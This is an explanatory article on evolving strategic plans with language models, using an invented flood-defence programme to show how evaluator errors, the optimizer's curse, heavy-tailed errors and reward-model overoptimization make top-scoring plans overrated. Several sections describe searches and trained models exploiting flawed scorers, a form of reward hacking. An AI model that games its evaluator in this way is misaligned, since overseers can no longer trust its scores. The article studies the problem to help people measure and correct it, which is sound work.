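# Evolutionary search for strategic plans and the difficulty of evaluating what it finds

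## How plans are evolved and what it takes to evaluate one

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for finding good solutions to a problem. A program scores a set of candidate solutions, makes altered and combined copies of those that score well, and repeats the process with the copies. Engineers developed early forms in the 1960s and 1970s for numerical design problems, and later versions produced antennas that NASA flew in space. The candidates can be anything that a computer can store and alter. Since about 2023 they have included ordinary prose, because language models can alter and combine texts, while earlier programs could do this only with numbers or code.

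An evolutionary search produces whatever scores well. For some mathematical problems, a program can check in under a second whether a candidate is correct. No program can do that for a plan to protect a valley from floods, so the result depends on how well people or machines can judge plans that nobody has carried out.

### Terms

A *candidate plan* is a complete proposal stating which actions to take, who takes them and in what order. A *strategy* sets only the aim and the broad approach, so many different plans can carry it out. *Strategic Positioning in Tactical Scenario Planning* (Whitacre, Abbass and colleagues, 2009), a study of military capability planning, points out that organisations usually state their strategic position as a vision, without measurable targets, while short-term plans are well suited to optimisation. A strategic plan is concrete enough to carry out, like a short-term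 plan, but its ends are years away and hard to measure.

A *world model* is anything that predicts what would happen if someone carried out a plan, such as a hand-built simulator, a predictor trained on data, or a language model. An *evaluator* gives a candidate a score or a verdict. It may run a world model to do so, and it can also be a person. *EvoX* (2026), a system that revises its own search method as it runs, treats the evaluator as a function that takes a candidate x and returns a score s(x) along with other output, and it limits the search to a fixed number of evaluations. A plan's true value, v(x), is what it would achieve in practice, but the search uses only s(x). A *false positive* is a bad plan that the evaluator passes, and a search *exploits the evaluator* when it finds plans whose high scores come from a flaw in the evaluator or the world model.

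### An invented example: thirty flood-defence projects

Suppose a river authority has a list of 30 possible projects, such as embankments, pumping stations, retention basins and a tidal barrier. It can build each project in any one of the next ten years or leave it out. That gives eleven options per project and 11^30, or about 1.7 × 10^31, possible programmes. A computer that scored a billion programmes every second would need more than 500 trillion years to finish. The write-up of each programme, with its budget, land purchases, contracts and responsibilities, fills 40 pages.

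Random sampling cannot replace evolutionary search here because the flood programme has 30 dimensions. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that the chance of finding the best solution by random sampling usually falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

### One generation

The search starts from a *population*, the set of candidates it holds at one time. A program can draw the first hundred timetables at random, and the authority's engineers can add a few of their own. The evaluator then scores every member. Suppose the score is the flood damage avoided minus the cost of building, in millions, and candidates A, B and C score 60, 50 and 40.

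Selection picks the parents of the next generation. Taking only the top scorer would throw away whatever is useful in the rest, so many schemes make the choice partly random. One common rule gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is its score and T, the temperature, sets how strongly scores affect the choice. If A, B and C are the only candidates, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent when T is 10, and 45, 32 and 23 per cent when T is 30.

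Mutation changes a single parent. It might move one pumping station from year three to year six. Any of the 30 projects can switch to any of ten other options, so each plan has 300 such neighbours. Recombination, or crossover, builds a child from two or more parents, for example by taking each project's date from either A or B. If A and B differ on 20 projects, there are 2^20 ways to do this, or just over a million. Some children will be unworkable, such as a plan that opens a pumping station two years before its power supply. The program must either repair these plans or rely on the evaluator to give them low scores.

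Each generation ends with replacement. The evaluator scores the new plans, which then replace the lowest-scoring plans in the population. If the program always keeps the best-scoring plan so far, the best score can never fall from one generation to the next, although the true value of the top-scoring plan may.

The loop runs until a plan reaches a target score or the evaluation budget runs out. It outperforms random sampling to the extent that similar plans have similar scores, because small changes to a good plan then tend to produce other good plans. If an excellent plan is surrounded by poor ones, the scores of nearby plans don't help locate it, and random sampling does about as well.

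### Keeping variety

Populations tend to fill up with near copies of whichever plan scored best early on. This hinders the search when reaching a better plan requires going through worse ones. For example, moving the tidal barrier to year two and dropping three embankments might together raise the score, though either change alone would lower it.

Many programs therefore split the population into *islands*, sub-populations that evolve separately for several generations. At intervals, the program copies the best plans from one island to the next, and it uses the best plans from the whole population to refill the islands whose average scores are lowest.

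An *archive* protects variety more directly. In MAP-Elites, an algorithm introduced by Mouret and Clune, the user picks a few features of interest and divides their ranges into cells. The program repeatedly takes a plan from a random occupied cell, varies it, and measures the new plan's features and score. It stores the new plan if the matching cell is empty or holds a plan with a lower score. For the flood programme, the features could be total cost and the share of money that goes upstream, each divided into ten steps. The search would then produce up to 100 plans, each the best found for its cell. The authority could compare them to see what it would give up by spending less, but it would have to check all of them instead of the single plan that an ordinary search produces.

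### Language models as the source of variation

Changing a date in a table is easy to program. Changing the argument of a 40-page document can be done with a simple method from *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023), which places several parents one after another in a language model's prompt and treats the text the model produces next as their child. The model continues the pattern, so the child tends to combine aspects of its parents, and nobody has to write new mutation and crossover rules for each field. Other systems give the model explicit instructions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system for research proposals, in which one component takes the top-ranked proposals and merges them, simplifies them, looks for analogies or adds support from the literature.

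It is hard to control how much a plan changes when it is written in prose. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) evolved trading rules written in English, which a model then translated into executable code. They could therefore measure how much a child differed from its parent by the share of time steps on which the two gave different trading signals. They asked the model for a low, medium or high degree of change. With prompting alone, the correlation between the requested and actual change was 0.018. Training the model on examples with measured changes raised it to 0.310, and further training on pairs of children, one closer to the request than the other, raised it to 0.824.

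Siper and colleagues also note that a small change to one comparison in a program can alter nearly every action it takes, while a larger rewrite can leave its behaviour unchanged. The same is presumably true of plans written in prose, so an official who has approved one draft cannot assume that another differing by a single sentence would play out similarly.

### Independent sampling and tree search

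A simpler method is to ask a language model for N plans, each from scratch, and keep the one with the best score. If each plan independently has a chance p of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the set's *coverage*, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell which plan is good. If p is one in a thousand and N is 800, coverage is 55 per cent. Evolution is meant to raise p during the search by starting each new draft from drafts that have already scored well.

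How much evolutionary search gains for the computing it uses is in dispute. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs of three methods on five tasks. They found that the usual comparison, which counts candidates, had given evolution roughly six times the computing budget of independent sampling. When they matched the budgets in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and removed results that exploited the scorer, evolution led by 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and method. It led by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on one task. The result does not carry over directly to prose plans, because the candidates were programs and the size of the lead varied with the language model. Even so, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims an advantage for evolution without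 counting tokens.

Researchers must also choose how to divide a given budget between the number of runs and their length. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026) writes the budget as B = k × t, for k independent runs of t iterations each, and criticises ranking methods at a single choice of k and t. A budget of 800 proposals allows one run of 800 iterations or 20 runs of 40, and a method that wins at one setting may lose at the other.

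Tree search builds a plan one decision at a time. For a flood programme, it would choose the works for year one, score several ways to continue, and extend the promising ones. It therefore has to score unfinished plans, and an unfinished flood programme has no obvious score, since an embankment built in year one may be worth little without a basin in year six. Evolutionary search usually alters complete plans, so it only has to score complete plans. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) claims this advantage for Mind Evolution, a system for travel and meeting plans written in prose.

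On the other hand, a single score does not show which of the 30 projects caused a poor result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks, found in every branch of the field that a single pass or fail reveals less as tasks take more steps, and that researchers respond by scoring the steps. Some searches combine the two approaches. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes one that keeps partial sequences of steps and can extend or recombine them, for instance by joining the start of one to the later part of another. A second process splits the problem into sub-goals and uses them to score the partial sequences.

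### Evaluators and what they cost

The authority could choose among six kinds of evaluator for the flood programme. The costs are rough, and those for the simulator and the human reader are assumed for this example.

| Evaluator | What it does with one programme | Cost per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Confirms that spending stays within each year's budget and that no project precedes one it depends on | Under a second of computing |
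| Simulator | Runs river, works and weather forward through many possible decades | 100 minutes of computing (100 runs of a minute) |
| Learned predictor | Estimates the simulator's result from earlier runs | A fraction of a second, once it has enough runs to learn from |
| Model judge (a language model as evaluator) | Reads the 40 pages and gives a verdict, or compares two plans | One or more model calls |
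| Human expert | Reads the 40 pages and gives a verdict | Two hours |
| Practice | Builds the projects | Ten years and the whole budget |

An exact checker makes no errors, but it can test only conditions that someone has written down. It can establish that the programme stays within budget, but not whether the town stays dry. Many successes of evolutionary search come from fields where such a check is enough. *Janus* (2026) reports that the checks behind the best-known results of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, take less than a second each, while representative scientific evaluations take hours or days. In one of its cases, congestion control in computer networks, evaluating a single configuration can take hours because the simulation must follow individual packets across many networks, workloads and random seeds. Every proposal needs an evaluation, so the total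 computing time grows with the search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's evaluators have a fixed time allowance, so their total computing hours rise in direct proportion to the number of calls to the language model.

One simulated future is seldom enough. Whitacre and colleagues group possible futures into scenarios, each of which a modeller can set up in many ways and run many times with different chance events. They then measure the robustness of a plan x as

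R(x) = Σ_j P(j) · [F_j(x) ≥ F_j*]

where P(j) is the probability of scenario j, F_j(x) is how well the plan performs in it, F_j* is the lowest performance that counts as success, and the square bracket equals 1 if the plan reaches that level and 0 if it does not. A flood programme that copes with a wet decade (probability 0.5) and a dry one (0.2), but fails if the sea rises quickly (0.3), has a robustness of 0.7. At 100 minutes per plan, 800 plans take 1,333 hours of computing, which a hundred machines finish in under 14 hours.

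Learned predictors and model judges are attractive because they avoid this expense. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), which applied MAP-Elites to stories and poems, asks a language model whether a text is good and uses the log-probability of "yes" against "no" as the score. It found pre-trained predictors easier to exploit than a general language model used as the judge. Co-Scientist has models debate proposals in pairs and turns the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. *EvoScientist* (2026) does much the same for research ideas, on the grounds that pairwise comparison can give a stable ranking even when single judgements are noisy and no absolute scale exists. Comparing all 800 flood programmes with one another would take 319,600 comparisons, each of 80 pages, so a tournament on that scale has to compare only some of the pairs. Real-world tests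 have to be more selective still. Gottweis and colleagues report laboratory tests of seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed, and each test exposed leukaemia cells to the drugs for three to four days.

With the default settings of Lee and colleagues, Mind Evolution generates up to 800 candidates for a single problem. Reviewing 800 plans would take one expert 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, even at a generous two hours per plan, or three minutes a page. If the government cuts the authority's budget after the first search, the expert has to start reading again.

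### Three separate difficulties

People who say nobody can check the output of such a search may mean any of three things, each of which can occur without the others.

There may be too many plans. If there were 800 one-page programmes and any engineer could evaluate one in five minutes, evaluating them all would take 67 hours, which is tedious but feasible. A quick test that discarded nine in ten without losing the good ones would cut that to under seven hours.

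A plan may be too long to read. A single programme of 4,000 pages, all of it routine construction, would take 200 hours to read at the same three minutes a page. By page 3,000, the reader may well have forgotten a clause on page 300 that contradicts the one they are reading. Even the 40-page version has 30 projects, which form 435 pairs that might conflict. Several readers can share the work, but two of them may both miss a contradiction between their parts.

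A reader may also be unable to foresee what a plan would do, however short it is. "Build the tidal barrier in year seven" takes a few seconds to read, but whether the town floods depends on storms, contractors' bids, land prices, and what upstream districts do once they know a barrier is coming. Whitacre and colleagues list fatigue, normative thinking and limits on the complexity of mental models among the weaknesses of scenarios that experts devise by hand, and propose simulation to support them. They also distinguish uncertainty that planners can express in probabilities from deep uncertainty, the kind nobody anticipated, which matters most in long-term planning. Planners have no P(j) to put into the formula for deep uncertainty. Spending more hours reading the plan does not help with this, and a simulator helps only as far as the authority has grounds to trust it.

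## Choosing the best-scoring plan when scores contain errors

A search ranks plans by their scores, s(x), and each score differs from the plan's true value, v(x), by some error. Even if these errors average zero over all the plans scored, the top-ranked plan's score is too high on average, because a plan can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, and most top-ranked plans are somewhat of both.

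### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

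The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, because it can then win without luck. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in the original simulation that had understated the effect. When the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. The many near copies in an evolving population are likely to have similar true values, which makes the effect large.

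A short calculation gives the size of the effect for any number of plans. Suppose that true values vary from plan to plan with standard deviation σ_v, that errors vary with standard deviation σ_e, and that both are normal, independent of each other and zero on average. The expected true value of a plan with score s is then

E[v | s] = r · s, where r = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

The factor r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, m_N standard deviations above the mean, with m_N about 1.42 for 8 draws and 3.18 for 800. Scores have a standard deviation of √(σ_v² + σ_e²), so the winner's expected score is m_N times that, and its expected true value is

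E[v of the winner] = m_N · σ_v² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²)

The rest of the winner's score is overstatement. The table gives all three quantities in units of σ_v.

| Plans scored | Standard deviation of error | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 800 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 4.05 |
| 800 | 3 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

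When half the variation in scores is error, scoring 800 plans instead of 8 still more than doubles the winner's true value, so the larger search is worthwhile. It also more than doubles the amount by which the winner's score overstates that value. When the error is three times as large, the best-scoring of 800 plans is worth no more than the best-scoring of 8 under the more accurate evaluator. A plan that scores 4.5 can be worth 2.25 or 0.45, depending on the size of the errors. These figures are somewhat too high for an evolved population, because similar plans amount to fewer independent draws.

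If every score has the same r, correcting the scores leaves their order unchanged, and the top plan is still the best choice among the candidates. Mistakes arise when someone compares the winner's uncorrected score with the value of an option from outside the search. Suppose the river authority already has a flood programme it knows is worth 2.5. A search over 800 alternatives produces a winner with a score of 4.5, which looks far better, but a plan with that score is worth only 2.25 on average.

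Ranking plans by expected true value can give a different order from ranking them by score when some scores are noisier than others. A plan that scores 4 with an error of 1 has an expected true value of 2, while a plan that scores 5 with an error of 2 has an expected true value of 1.

Conventional confidence intervals do not fix this. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows that they are unreliable for an option picked because it did best, such as the most effective policy in a randomised trial. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the average as the factor r does above. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correction of this type reduced bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. Estimating r is difficult for strategic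 plans because it requires a record of how far past scores were from the truth, and few planners have one for plans that run for decades.

Planners can reduce some errors by scoring each plan more than once. If a simulator draws different weather on each run, the average of four runs has half the error of a single run. Suppose σ_v and σ_e both equal 1, and planners quadruple the number of evaluations to 3,200. Scoring 3,200 plans once each would yield a winner worth about 2.5, while scoring 800 plans four times each would yield one worth about 2.8. Repetition doesn't reduce an error in the simulator's assumptions, because every run contains it.

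### Errors with heavier tails than the true values

An evaluator can make very large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, and a larger search can then do worse than a smaller one. Suppose a bug in the simulator adds 10 points to one plan in 200, on top of ordinary errors with a standard deviation of 1. Among 8 plans, usually none is affected, and the winner's expected true value is 0.97. Among 800 plans, about four are affected and one of them nearly always wins, so the winner's expected true value falls to about 0.7.

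Because this bug always adds the same amount, a search over many thousands of plans would eventually find good ones among those the bug affects. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors with no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They ask what happens to the expected true value of the candidates that score above a threshold t as t rises without limit.

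If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of the accepted plans returns to the population average as the score threshold rises. Accepting only plans with enormous scores is then no better than picking a plan at random. The proof requires a condition slightly stronger than heavy tails. If the errors are independent but have light tails, as normal errors do, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

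The two results differ because large totals arise in different ways. If a true value and an error are both normal with equal spread and add up to 9, each is probably near 4.5. With heavy tails, a very large total is most likely the sum of one extreme value and one ordinary value. When the errors have the heavier tail, the extreme value is nearly always the error.

Even when errors have light tails, selecting plans with high scores can fail if the errors depend on the plans' true values, as Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample. True values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores a plan exactly if its true value is more than one standard deviation from the mean, and otherwise makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. But the highest scores come almost entirely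 from mediocre plans with large errors, so the expected true value of the accepted plans falls to zero as the threshold rises.

Evidence on which case applies in practice is limited. Kwa and colleagues measured scores from two open-source reward models, language models trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model were roughly normal. Light-tailed scores like these suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. A second test, on random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. The researchers also think that errors in practice probably do depend on true value. A simulator that models a river valley over several decades could also have very different errors from a model that scores short chat replies.

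Capping scores would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but it would discard information when true values are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where a capped score makes a huge loss look the same as a moderate one. Many strategic plans have the same problem, because one rare disaster can outweigh decades of ordinary results.

### How errors pass from parents to children

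Evolutionary search selects plans repeatedly, so it matters whether children inherit their parents' errors. They do not if the error is random and independent in each evaluation. A parent that scored 4.5 but is worth 2.25 will have children worth about 2.25, less any harm from mutations, and their scores will average about the same. The search mostly loses efficiency, because it has bred from a parent that was ranked too high. The harm can be greater if the program always keeps the best-scoring plan and never scores it again, because a plan with one lucky score can then stay ranked above better plans with accurate scores for the rest of the run.

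A plan's children can inherit errors that come from the evaluator's assumptions. A simulator whose pumps never lose power overrates any plan that relies on pumps, and most children of such a plan rely on pumps too. Scoring them again in the same simulator doesn't reveal the error. If children inherit both the true value and the error in full, and mutation keeps the spread of each constant, selection raises the two in proportion to their variances, so a share r of each generation's gain in score is real and the rest is error. When the errors are three times as large as the differences in true value, r is one tenth, so a run that raised the best score by 20 points would have improved the plan by about 2.

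The closest experimental evidence comes from repeated training of language models. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a model attempts each mathematics problem N times and an automatic verifier selects an answer that passes. The model is then trained to prefer that answer to one that failed, so any mistake by the verifier carries into the next round. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, N = 2 produced 5,246 training pairs and an average score of 21.7 ± 0.5 on five tests, up from 17.9 before training. Raising N to 16 tripled the number of pairs but lowered the average to 20.7 ± 0.3.

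Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to lucky guesses (right answers from faulty reasoning), which become more common as N grows, but their comparison does not isolate that cause. They also argue that learning from very rare answers forces larger and less stable changes in the model, which could lower results even with a perfect verifier.

### Evaluators that only pass or fail a plan

For an evaluator that gives only a verdict, let g be the share of candidates that are good, a the chance that a good plan passes, and b the chance that a bad plan passes. By Bayes' rule, the share of passing plans that are good is

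P(good | pass) = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

Suppose a search produces 10,000 plans, of which 10 are good, and a checker passes every good plan and 1 per cent of the bad ones. It passes the 10 good plans and about 100 of the 9,990 bad ones. Only about 9 per cent of the plans that pass are good, even though the checker classifies 99 per cent of all the plans correctly.

Lowering b, the checker's false-positive rate, does the most to increase the share of passing plans that are good. If the checker passed one bad plan in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, about half the passing plans would be good. Keeping the original checker and adding a second with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would leave about one bad plan alongside the 10 good ones, provided the two make unrelated mistakes. If both overlooked the same faults, the second checker would not remove the bad plans that the first one passed.

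Generating more plans from the same source does not change the share of passing plans that are good. If a search produced 100,000 plans, about 1,100 would pass and 100 of those would be good, which is still 9 per cent. Evolution can change the share in either direction because it breeds from plans that passed. It raises g if the good plans have good children, and b if the children of false positives inherit the fault that the checker missed.

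### The ceiling on trying again until something passes

People often use a pass-or-fail evaluator by asking a language model for new attempts until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this method's accuracy on a given problem cannot exceed P(good | pass), however many attempts are allowed. In the example above, coverage is already above 99.9 per cent, but a plan that passes has only a 9 per cent chance of being good.

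One test of the idea used short programming tasks from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task's original tests served as the evaluator, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether a program was actually correct. Most models produced at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the hidden ones.

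Weaker models produced false positives more often. For several of them, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so no number of further attempts could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor original tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best limit on the number of attempts. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each false positive, and ignored the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. At that penalty, using a passing program has a positive expected value only if the program has more than an 80 per cent chance of being correct. With high enough penalties, the best number of attempts was zero.

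The best limit on attempts is low because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts and rarely succeeds on the rest, so a larger share of its passes on those harder tasks is false. This share rose steeply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and gradually for others, such as Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their experiments covered only short programs with tests written by people, so the exact limits may not apply elsewhere. The ceiling, however, follows from the arithmetic and applies to any evaluator with false positives.

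Rao and colleagues tested this pattern with human judges and proved that, for problems on which one attempt in N passes, the expected share of false positives rises with N. If a verifier passes all right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones, about 1 per cent of the answers it passes are wrong when half of all attempts are right, but 91 per cent are wrong when only one attempt in a thousand is right. Someone who does not know how hard a problem is can estimate its difficulty from how long the model took to pass.

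Human experts then judged mathematics answers that the verifier had passed. They rejected 28 per cent of them when it took two attempts to get both a pass and a fail, 35 per cent when it took three or four, and 49 per cent when it took five to eight. With two language models as judges, the trend was the same, but they missed many of the errors and put the false-positive share at 24 and 13 per cent for the group that took longest. A planner who counts failed attempts therefore has some evidence about a passing plan before reading it, because a pass on the seven-hundredth attempt deserves more suspicion than a pass on the second.

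### Over-optimisation of learned evaluators

In the normal-error calculation, the winner's true value keeps rising with the number of candidates, though more slowly than its score. When the evaluator is itself a trained model, the true value can fall as candidates are added. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true values. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers, and used these smaller models as evaluators.

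Best-of-n selection is independent sampling that keeps the top-scoring of n answers. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original one. They found that the true reward R follows

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

R is zero without selection, and α and β are constants for a given evaluator. For 8 candidates d is 1.10, and for 800 it is 2.38. R rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, R would peak at 1.0 with about 150 candidates and drop to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000. R fell less steeply with larger evaluators, and more training data also helped. With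 fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size did little better than chance.

Independent normal errors cannot produce a decline, because E[v | s] always rises with s. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the evaluator's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the evaluator may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores, so they expected no decline from independent errors. They suggest that the errors depend on true value, in that whatever earns an answer an undeserved score may also make the answer worse.

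Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model over many steps: R = d(α − β log d). In one way, reinforcement learning is closer to evolution than best-of-n is, since each step starts from the result of the previous one, while best-of-n always samples from the same source. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, periodically retraining the evaluator on fresh judgements would reduce the decline but not change the loss from ordinary noise.

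*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same behaviour in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning formula fit the results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the problem as choosing among independent normal draws on the basis of M pairwise comparisons, and prove that the gain in true value cannot exceed

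σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the limit on KL, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to the question at hand. When K is small, the strength of selection limits the gain. Beyond that, only more comparisons can raise the bound, and they do so very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37 per cent.

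Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, three smaller evaluators and up to 8,192 candidates per question. For each evaluator, the true gain at the best number of candidates grew roughly in line with √(log M), including when chance had reversed about a third of the comparisons. For the smallest evaluator, a formula with log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence that growth is very slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

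Their theory also implies that K should grow in step with log(pM), so the number of candidates worth choosing among grows, very roughly, in proportion to the number of comparisons behind the evaluator. A model can compare chat answers quickly, but an expert who needs two hours to assess each flood programme would take 1.2 million hours to compare 300,000 pairs.

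## When checking a plan is easier than producing it

Expert time would be less of an obstacle if judging a plan took far less work than producing one, and many AI researchers expect that it does. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023), who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, called this a general principle that holds in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could not build. Leike accepted that cryptography is an exception, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He was also unsure about economic policy, where he doubted that anyone has a good way to tell which policies work.

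### Plans whose actions have certain results

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, makes the claim precise. A standard planning problem called STRIPS describes the world as a list of conditions, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which make some conditions true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to one where the goal conditions hold.

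To check a plan, a plan validator keeps track of the current state. For each action in order, it confirms that the preconditions hold and then applies the effects. After the last action, it confirms that the goal holds. The time this takes grows in proportion to the plan's length.

Deciding whether any plan exists is much harder, because n conditions allow 2^n states and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. To test whether a plan of at most N steps connects two states, Bylander's method tries every possible midpoint and repeats the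 test on each half. It stores only about log N states at once, but it can take impractically long. Most specialists believe that no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The problem stays this hard even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It becomes easier if actions can only make conditions true, because the shortest plan then has no more steps than there are conditions. This version is still NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed plan quickly but may need a very long time to find one. A flood programme is roughly of this type if finished embankments stay finished.

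A plan that a program can check easily may be far too long for a person to check. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 discs. An ordinary computer can check these in about a second. A person who read one move per second for eight hours a day would need about 36 days, and would probably lose track of the discs on the first day. With 64 discs, even a computer that checked a billion moves per second would need about 585 years.

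Nobody has to read the moves, however, because they follow a short rule. You can move 20 discs by moving the top 19 to the spare peg, then moving the largest disc, and then moving the 19 onto it. If the rule works for 19 discs, it works for 20, and it works for one. A person can follow that argument in a minute and leave the individual moves to a program.

In *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) proved that many long plans have no short description. One of their examples is a binary counter that must step through all its values, with a free choice between two actions at each step. A 20-bit counter has 2^1,048,575 shortest plans, so it takes more than a million bits to specify one of them.

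Some solvable problems probably don't have even one plan with a short, useful description. Bäckström and Jonsson showed that if every solvable problem had a plan with a compact description that a computer could check quickly and use to list the actions efficiently, then NP would equal PSPACE, which few specialists expect. So when a reviewer asks for a short explanation of a very long plan, the plan may not have the structure to allow one.

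### Plans whose actions have uncertain results

Checking becomes harder when an action can fail. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), use the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. The plan "dig, dig, build" produces a moat with probability 3/4, so the castle stands at the end with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

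A failed attempt to build may also destroy the moat, so the order of the actions matters. Digging three times and then trying to build twice succeeds with probability 0.656, while digging twice, trying to build, digging again and trying again succeeds with probability 0.672. To calculate these figures, an evaluator has to track the probability of every state. The sand castle problem has only two conditions and four states, but a problem with 30 conditions can have more than a billion states.

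Littman and colleagues measured how hard it is to decide whether a plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold, and how hard it is to decide whether any such plan exists. These are their results for plans no longer than the problem description:

| Kind of plan | Judging one plan | Deciding whether a good enough plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, certain results | P-complete | NP-complete |
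| Fixed sequence, uncertain results | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Order partly open, worst order counts, uncertain results | co-NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Steps that repeat until some condition holds | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In an NP problem, the question is whether at least one combination of choices works, and one working example is enough to prove it. In a PP problem, the question is whether more than half of all combinations work, which no single example can prove. NP^PP covers problems that a computer could solve by guessing a plan and then answering a PP question about it, and co-NP^PP is the corresponding class for proving that no bad case exists. Specialists believe that P, NP, PP, NP^PP and PSPACE are in order from easiest to hardest, though they have not proved that any two differ.

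Judging a fixed sequence of actions is still easier than finding one, but it may no longer be feasible. For plans with repeated steps, such as "keep pumping until the level falls", judging is as hard as finding by this measure, even if the result of every action is certain.

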